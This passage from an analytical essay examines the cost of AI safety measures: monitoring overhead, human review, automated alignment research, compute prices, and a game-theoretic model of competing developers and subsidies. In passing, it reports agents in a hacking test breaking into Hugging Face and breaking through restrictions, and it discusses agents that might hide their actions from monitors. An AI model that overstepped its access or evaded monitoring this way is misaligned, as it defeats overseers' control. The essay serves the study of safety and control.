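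If researchers need to find only one solution that works for all future systems, the tax matters less. The solution is affordable as long as its total cost is below what humanity can raise in time. For example, if the solution would cost $1 billion without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise its cost to $11 billion, which is still affordable if people can raise $100 billion.

Time is a limit as well as money. Leike warns that developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind. Using eleven times as much compute causes little delay if the agents can work in parallel, but much more if each experiment depends on the last.

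### Do automated researchers improve with each model?

A better model should be a better researcher, and developers can put it into the same loop with little extra work. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better when they planned their own experiments than when they followed a fixed workflow, so future agents may do better still if they plan better. But neither study tested successive generations of models on the same problem, so we don't know how large this improvement would be.

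Evaluation doesn't improve as easily. Benchmarks become too easy as models get better, and new kinds of failure have no benchmark. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. If each experiment took two days instead of 30 minutes, 150 of them would need 7,200 chip-hours instead of 75, and five agents working in parallel would need 60 days instead of 15 hours to run them.

Capability researchers can use the same agents and usually get clear feedback sooner because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, capabilities are generally easy to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. If automation made capability research ten times faster and alignment research five times faster, developers would make half as much alignment progress per generation of models as before.

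Human checking could produce such a difference. If people must spend 10% of an alignment project's original time checking the results, agents can make the project at most ten times faster, even if they do everything else instantly. If checking takes only 2% of a capability project's original time, agents can make that project up to fifty times faster.

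## What falling compute prices do to the tax

Cheaper computing reduces the cost of running a monitor, but not the cost of having a person check its alerts. "Cheaper computing" can mean either a lower price for a fixed level of AI capability or a lower price for an hour of chip time. The price of capability has been falling fast, while chip rents rose over much of 2026.

### The price of capability and the price of chips

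*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. Its example is FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Each token from the newer model costs more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

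In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same range using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the price of a fixed score fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. They attribute a factor of about 1.4 to cheaper hardware and 3.2 to better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. The remaining factor of 1.15 probably comes from lower profit margins. They also found that the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models got larger and reasoned for longer.

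Some older estimates are much higher. With data up to early 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Those figures compare prices per token and ignore how many tokens a model needs, which matters a great deal for reasoning models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, also uses token prices but groups models into market tiers, and finds that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These declines are slower, but the models in a tier can also improve over time, so the prices aren't for a constant product.

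Chips themselves improve more gradually. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, the price of an operation would take almost six years to fall tenfold.

Chip rents depend on current scarcity, so they can rise even while new chips offer better value. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or 38%. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These two measures differ from the contract prices, so the figures don't form one exact series.

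The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, a sign of a weaker market. But in the last week of November, rents rose for the H100, H200 and B200 and fell only for the B300, the most expensive of Nvidia's newer chips in the comparison (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)).

### Why a lower price can raise the tax

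A developer pays for safety partly in compute and partly in people's time. Dividing both costs by the cost of the compute that runs the product gives

tax = safety compute / product compute + human cost / (price × product compute)

Price cancels out of the first term because the developer pays the same price for both kinds of compute. A monitor that uses a fifth as much compute as the product adds 20% to compute costs whether chips are cheap or expensive. The second term still depends on price, and it grows when chips get cheaper.

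Suppose a developer uses $100 million of compute for its product, monitors all of it at OpenAI's 20% overhead, and pays $5 million for human safety work. The tax is 20% + 5% = 25%. If the price of compute falls tenfold and usage stays the same, the product's compute costs $10 million. Monitoring still adds 20%, but the human work now adds 50%, so the tax rises to 70%.

The developer is still better off, since its safety bill has fallen from $25 million to $7 million. The percentage rose only because the product got cheaper faster than the safety work did. But the higher percentage matters for competition, because a rival that skips the safety work can now undercut the developer by a much larger fraction.

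Usage usually grows when compute prices fall, and the table shows how much the effect on the tax depends on that growth. In each row, the tax starts at 25% and the price of compute then falls tenfold.

| Product compute | Safety compute | Human work | Compute term | Human term | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 10× | 10× | Same | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 10× | 10× | 10× | 20% | 50% | 70% |
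| 10× | Same | Same | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 10× | 16× | Same | 32% | 5% | 37% |
| 100× | 100× | Same | 20% | 0.5% | 20.5% |

The tax shrinks most when the developer does the safety computation once and then uses the model more. Adversarial training and distillation work this way until a new model or new kind of attack requires another round. A monitor that reads every token keeps the compute term constant. That term grows if safety compute grows faster than usage, for example if agents take on more complicated work and the monitor has to write more reasoning about each step.

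Human work is the hardest part to hold constant. If people review every serious alert and alerts grow in proportion to usage, ten times the usage requires ten times the reviewers, and the tax goes back to 70%. The developer can avoid this while clearly preserving the protection by reducing false alarms or using AI reviewers. Leaving more alerts unread would also avoid it, but might weaken the protection.

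Automated research and auditing move costs from the human-work term to the compute term. Suppose AI agents take over $4 million of the $5 million of human work and use $1 million of compute. At today's compute price, the tax falls only from 25% to 22%. If the price falls tenfold and usage doesn't grow, the tax is 31% with automation and 70% without it. Replacing people with compute can therefore be worthwhile even when it saves little at first, provided the agents do the work as well as people do.

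At the largest developers, growth in compute use has so far outweighed falling prices. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Human safety work worth 5% of Anthropic's compute spending would have cost about $22 million in 2023 and would cost about $2 billion a year now. Unless Anthropic's spending on people has grown as fast as its compute spending, the human term of the tax has shrunk.

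Higher rents have the opposite effect. A 38% rise in the price of compute would lower the tax in the original example from 25% to 23.6%, while raising the safety bill from $25 million to about $33 million. During a shortage, the rent may understate what the monitor costs. SemiAnalysis described short-term chip rental as sold out in early 2026. A company that can't get more chips has to take the monitor's compute from its customers. With a 20% overhead on everything, only 83% of its chips' capacity remains for the product, so the company loses the revenue from the other 17%.

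### When models need less compute for the same work

Most of the fall in the price of capability comes from models that need less computation, so the fall changes the compute term as well. If the product and its monitor both become five times as efficient, the ratio of their compute stays the same. But some checks take a fixed amount of compute per task. If a check uses 1 unit and the task uses 5, the overhead is 20%, and it rises to 100% once the task needs only 1 unit.

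The overhead can instead fall if the monitor's job doesn't get harder. Recognizing a request for a known poison takes a fixed level of ability, which quickly gets cheaper, while the product may use the newest model, which costs more to run each year. Suppose the monitor's cost per token falls to a fifth in a year and the product's total cost triples. If the product costs more only because its model is larger, a 20% overhead falls to about 1.3%. If it costs more only because it writes three times as many tokens, the monitor has three times as much to read, and the overhead falls only to 4%.

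Monitoring an agent that might hide what it is doing is different, because the monitor may have to improve along with the agent. If the monitor also needs the newest model, its cost rises with the product's and the overhead stays near 20%. How much falling compute prices reduce the cost of monitoring therefore depends largely on whether weaker models can monitor stronger ones, which Brown and McAleer disagree about.

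Even the cheap case may not keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that tests may overstate how well they do. An attacker would look for the inputs on which a brittle monitor fails. Epoch also thinks that models below some minimum size probably can't have strong general abilities as agents. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell much more slowly at low levels of performance. The price of the lowest range of GPQA scores fell 1.7-fold a year, compared with 31-fold for the highest. The price of simple monitors may therefore fall less than the headline figures suggest.

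### Delay

Buying more chips doesn't always make a safety check faster. A developer can draw 16 answers at once and keep the best, which takes little longer than drawing one, but many other checks involve steps that have to happen in order. In a debate, the second speaker has to wait for the first, and a monitor can't judge an action before the agent proposes it. If an agent waits three seconds for approval before each of 200 steps, the job takes ten minutes longer, even if the approvals cost nothing.

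According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold. This growth lets developers run and monitor many more agents, but it doesn't mean each one finishes sooner. Faster chips and smaller monitors do shorten the wait, but a person given half an hour to investigate an alert still needs about that long.

Developers can avoid the wait by running the monitor alongside the agent, as OpenAI does, but some harm may then happen before the monitor reacts. That risk is probably acceptable for reversible actions, such as editing a draft, but a few seconds' wait seems worthwhile before the agent sends money or deletes the only copy of a database.

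Delays in development may get more expensive as the price of capability falls. If that price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, then by the time a product is released three months late, the same capability costs 33–44% less than it did on the planned release date. For a delay of two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, the drop is about 6–8%. The pause may not have delayed any product by the full two weeks, and a product that is better than its rivals' doesn't have to match their prices. Still, this part of the tax grows when progress speeds up, even if safety compute is cheap.

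### Spending heavily on a few risky tasks

According to one argument, even safety methods that need extremely large amounts of compute are practical if developers use them only on tasks where a catastrophe is possible. The overhead is f × (M − 1), as for best-of-N on a fraction of tasks, where f is now the share of the product's compute that goes to risky tasks and M is the factor by which protection multiplies the compute they need. If protection multiplies compute by 100 on tasks that make up 0.1% of the total, the overhead is 0.001 × 99, or about 10%. This undermines the assumption that developers can't use such compute-intensive methods and stay competitive. Whether a developer can keep the overhead near 10% depends mostly on how well it can identify the risky tasks.

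The first difficulty is that f is a share of compute, not tasks. Risky tasks, such as running a large research project or reorganizing a company's network, may be unusually long. If 0.1% of tasks are risky and each uses 20 times the average compute, they take up 2% of the compute, and the overhead is 198%.

False alarms also use a lot of compute. Suppose a classifier finds every risky task but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Tasks that make up about 1.1% of the compute then get the 100-fold treatment, which raises total compute by 109%, and nearly all of that increase is wasted on harmless tasks. To keep the increase near 20%, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.1% or lower. A cascade can help reach that rate. Anthropic's final classifier system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, so such low rates are possible for clearly defined misuse. Predicting which of an agent's tasks could lead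 to a catastrophe is harder.

The tasks that the classifier misses limit the benefit, however much the developer spends on treatment. If the classifier finds 90% of the risk, even a perfect treatment leaves the other 10%. A better classifier can reduce that remainder, but raising the treatment's cost from 100-fold to 1,000-fold can't.

A developer can easily put its safety effort in the wrong place, as OpenAI did. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking skills, and OpenAI began to monitor such tests comprehensively only afterward. A hacking test is obviously risky in hindsight, but a misaligned agent could also start something dangerous during a task that looks ordinary, and the task's description wouldn't reveal the risk beforehand.

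Restricting what agents can do may work better than predicting what they will do. Many companies let only a few trusted employees move money from the main bank account, and everyone else has to ask them. A developer could likewise give the passwords for critical systems only to heavily checked agents and make other agents send them requests. The developer would no longer have to guess which of a million tasks is dangerous, because the dangerous actions would all go through the checked agents. This takes work to set up and adds delay, and it fails if an ordinary agent can break through the restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did.

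There also has to be a method that makes good use of 100 times the compute, because using more compute doesn't reliably improve safety. For example, drawing 100 answers doesn't lower the minimum error rate set by a filter's consistent mistakes. Reading every activation with a natural language autoencoder takes about 500 times the model's own compute, so reading just 0.1% of them would add about 50% to the model's compute. The autoencoder's explanations also still contain errors.

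The average can also hide large differences in what customers pay. If the developer charges each customer for the safety compute used on their tasks, most pay nothing extra and a few pay 100 times the usual price. Those few, whose tasks most need protection, can switch to a less careful rival. The developer can keep them by spreading the cost over everyone, which raises all prices by 10%. A hospital or a bank might willingly pay for the extra protection, but someone who wants help with an attack would not.

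### A model of competing developers

The tax formula doesn't say what developers will do with the money they save when compute gets cheaper. They could buy more safety, or they could put everything into beating their rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. The results are

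p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. (The Greek letters are unrelated to those in earlier formulas.) The exponents β and α describe how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and A and B are constants. The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect safety. If θ is negative, more capable systems are safer, which could happen if customers bought only safe ones.

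A developer's chance of winning the market equals its share of the developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. In the main version of the model, each developer can independently cause a disaster, while in another version only the winner can.

Putting the first equation into the second shows that safety is proportional to X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ). If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster therefore change by a factor of

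c^(α − θβ)

Cheaper compute lets developers buy more of both kinds. If α exceeds θβ, the extra safety compute outweighs the extra danger from better performance. Jensen and colleagues' Claim 1 says that this condition also decides the outcome when identical developers compete: a lower price makes a disaster less likely if α is greater than θβ, and more likely if it is smaller. (The introduction to their paper words the condition the other way round, but the claim and its derivation agree.)

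Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. Ten times the compute, split in the same proportions as before, multiplies the odds by 1.78 if θ is 0.5, but by 0.56 if θ is 1.5.

Competing developers may not keep the same division, however. The table compares a fixed division with the model's equilibrium, in which neither of two identical developers can gain by changing its own spending. Each developer's odds start at 9 to 1, and the price of compute then falls tenfold. For simplicity, the calculation assumes independent risks and sets d to 0, so the developers lose only the prize in a disaster.

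| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds after the price falls, fixed division | 16 to 1 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Odds after the price falls, equilibrium | 13.4 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| Growth in safety compute, equilibrium | 7.4× | 12.3× |
| Growth in performance compute, equilibrium | 11.1× | 8.0× |
| Safety's share of compute, before and after | 18%, 13% | 22%, 30% |

The developers' choices reduce the effect of the falling price but don't reverse it. When a disaster is already unlikely, more safety adds little to the chance of collecting the prize, so developers move compute toward performance. When a disaster becomes more likely, they move some back to safety. In both cases they spend most of what they save on more compute. Their total spending rises by 4% when θ is 0.5 and falls by 10% when θ is 1.5.

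The share of compute that developers use for safety moves in the opposite direction from safety. When θ is 1.5, they increase safety compute 12-fold, more than they increase performance compute, but the world still becomes more dangerous. A company that reports devoting a growing share of its compute to safety may simply be facing a harder problem.

Nobody has measured θ for the risk of a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues cite an early Anthropic finding as a case where cheaper compute might improve safety. Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and training for harmlessness scale similarly with model size. This is weak evidence, because scores on harmlessness tests are a poor measure of the odds of avoiding a catastrophe.

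Measurements like Canale's offer another rough guide. In the model, keeping safety constant requires safety compute to grow as performance compute to the power θβ/α, so cheaper compute helps if this exponent is below 1. Canale's exponent of 0.48 for correcting risky dispositions is relative to the number of parameters. If developers scale training data in proportion to parameters, the exponent relative to training compute is about 0.24, or about 0.5 for his largest models. If every model instead trains on the same amount of data, the exponent for his largest models is about 1, the threshold. These tests are also a poor proxy for catastrophic risk, but they show what researchers would need to measure.

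### Subsidizing one developer

Cloud companies already give some AI developers cheaper compute, and a government could do the same. Jensen and colleagues therefore studied what happens when developers pay different prices.

A large enough subsidy for one developer can raise the chance of a safe outcome to any desired level, as long as the developers lose something in a disaster (d above 0). The subsidized developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can put its cheap compute into safety. A small subsidy can lower the chance of a safe outcome, because the developer may use it mainly to compete harder.

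The result for large subsidies depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a developer also values performance apart from winning, perhaps because it wants advanced AI sooner, it may keep putting compute into performance even after its rivals fall behind. A large subsidy also makes one company almost certain to win, and the model doesn't count that concentration of power as a harm.

If one developer turns compute into performance more efficiently than the other, which one it is better to subsidize depends on θ. When θ is high, both developers are tempted to neglect safety, and subsidizing the more efficient one reduces the pressure on it. When θ is low and both can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the less efficient one, because this keeps the rivals close and the weaker one doesn't have to neglect safety to catch up. In Jensen and colleagues' examples, which halve the price for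 the subsidized developer, giving no subsidy is safest when θ is very high.

Suppose one developer thinks safety is easy to achieve and the other thinks it is hard. In the model, subsidizing the one who thinks it is hard gives a safer outcome if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two disagree enough. The subsidy may not give a safer outcome if they disagree only moderately, or if either developer can cause a disaster.

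When one developer is more cautious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidizing it often makes the world less safe than subsidizing its rival. The less cautious rival would respond to a stronger competitor by cutting safety, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for that. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it has less reason to cut safety, and the cautious developer won't cut as much to compete as the rival would have.

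### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their model with a general formula, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. They describe the claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. An exception could exist among the combinations they didn't try.

The model also treats compute as the only input, so it leaves out the human term of the tax formula, which makes up 50 of the 70 percentage points in the example where prices fall tenfold and usage stays the same. If safety needs more human judgment than performance does, cheap compute will help performance more. In the model, this would mean a lower α, which makes a fall in price less likely to improve safety.

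The model's developers each make one choice, at the same time, and know everything about one another. Real developers watch what their rivals release and can change course after an accident. The model also leaves out new companies, although cheaper compute would let more of them enter the market. If each developer independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one would be 81% with two developers and 59% with five. Cheaper compute could therefore make every developer somewhat safer and still increase the total risk by adding developers.

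The model also doesn't include laws that require a minimum level of safety. If every developer has to spend the same 20% on monitoring, the monitoring still uses compute, but no developer gains a competitive advantage by skipping it.

### What developers actually spend

It is hard to tell from public accounts how developers divide their spending. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, though it couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. The breakdown has no category for safety spending, which is spread across all of the categories. Safety training falls under research compute, monitoring of customers' use under other compute, and alignment researchers' pay under staff.

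A separate safety category would be hard to define anyway. RLHF makes a model more useful as well as safer, so a company could count all, part or none of it as safety. Two companies with identical budgets could report very different shares.

OpenAI's 20% is the most specific figure from a leading developer, but it applies only to the compute that the company monitors. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 10% to the total if it covered half of OpenAI's compute, and 2% if it covered a tenth.

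A spokesperson said OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers, although the company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. OpenAI accepted this cost and a two-week pause, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. So at least one leading developer was willing to accept a substantial tax that its closest rival hadn't matched in the same way. It did so just after a serious and very public failure, when a developer has the most reason to fear another. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said how long it lasts will depend partly on market pressure.
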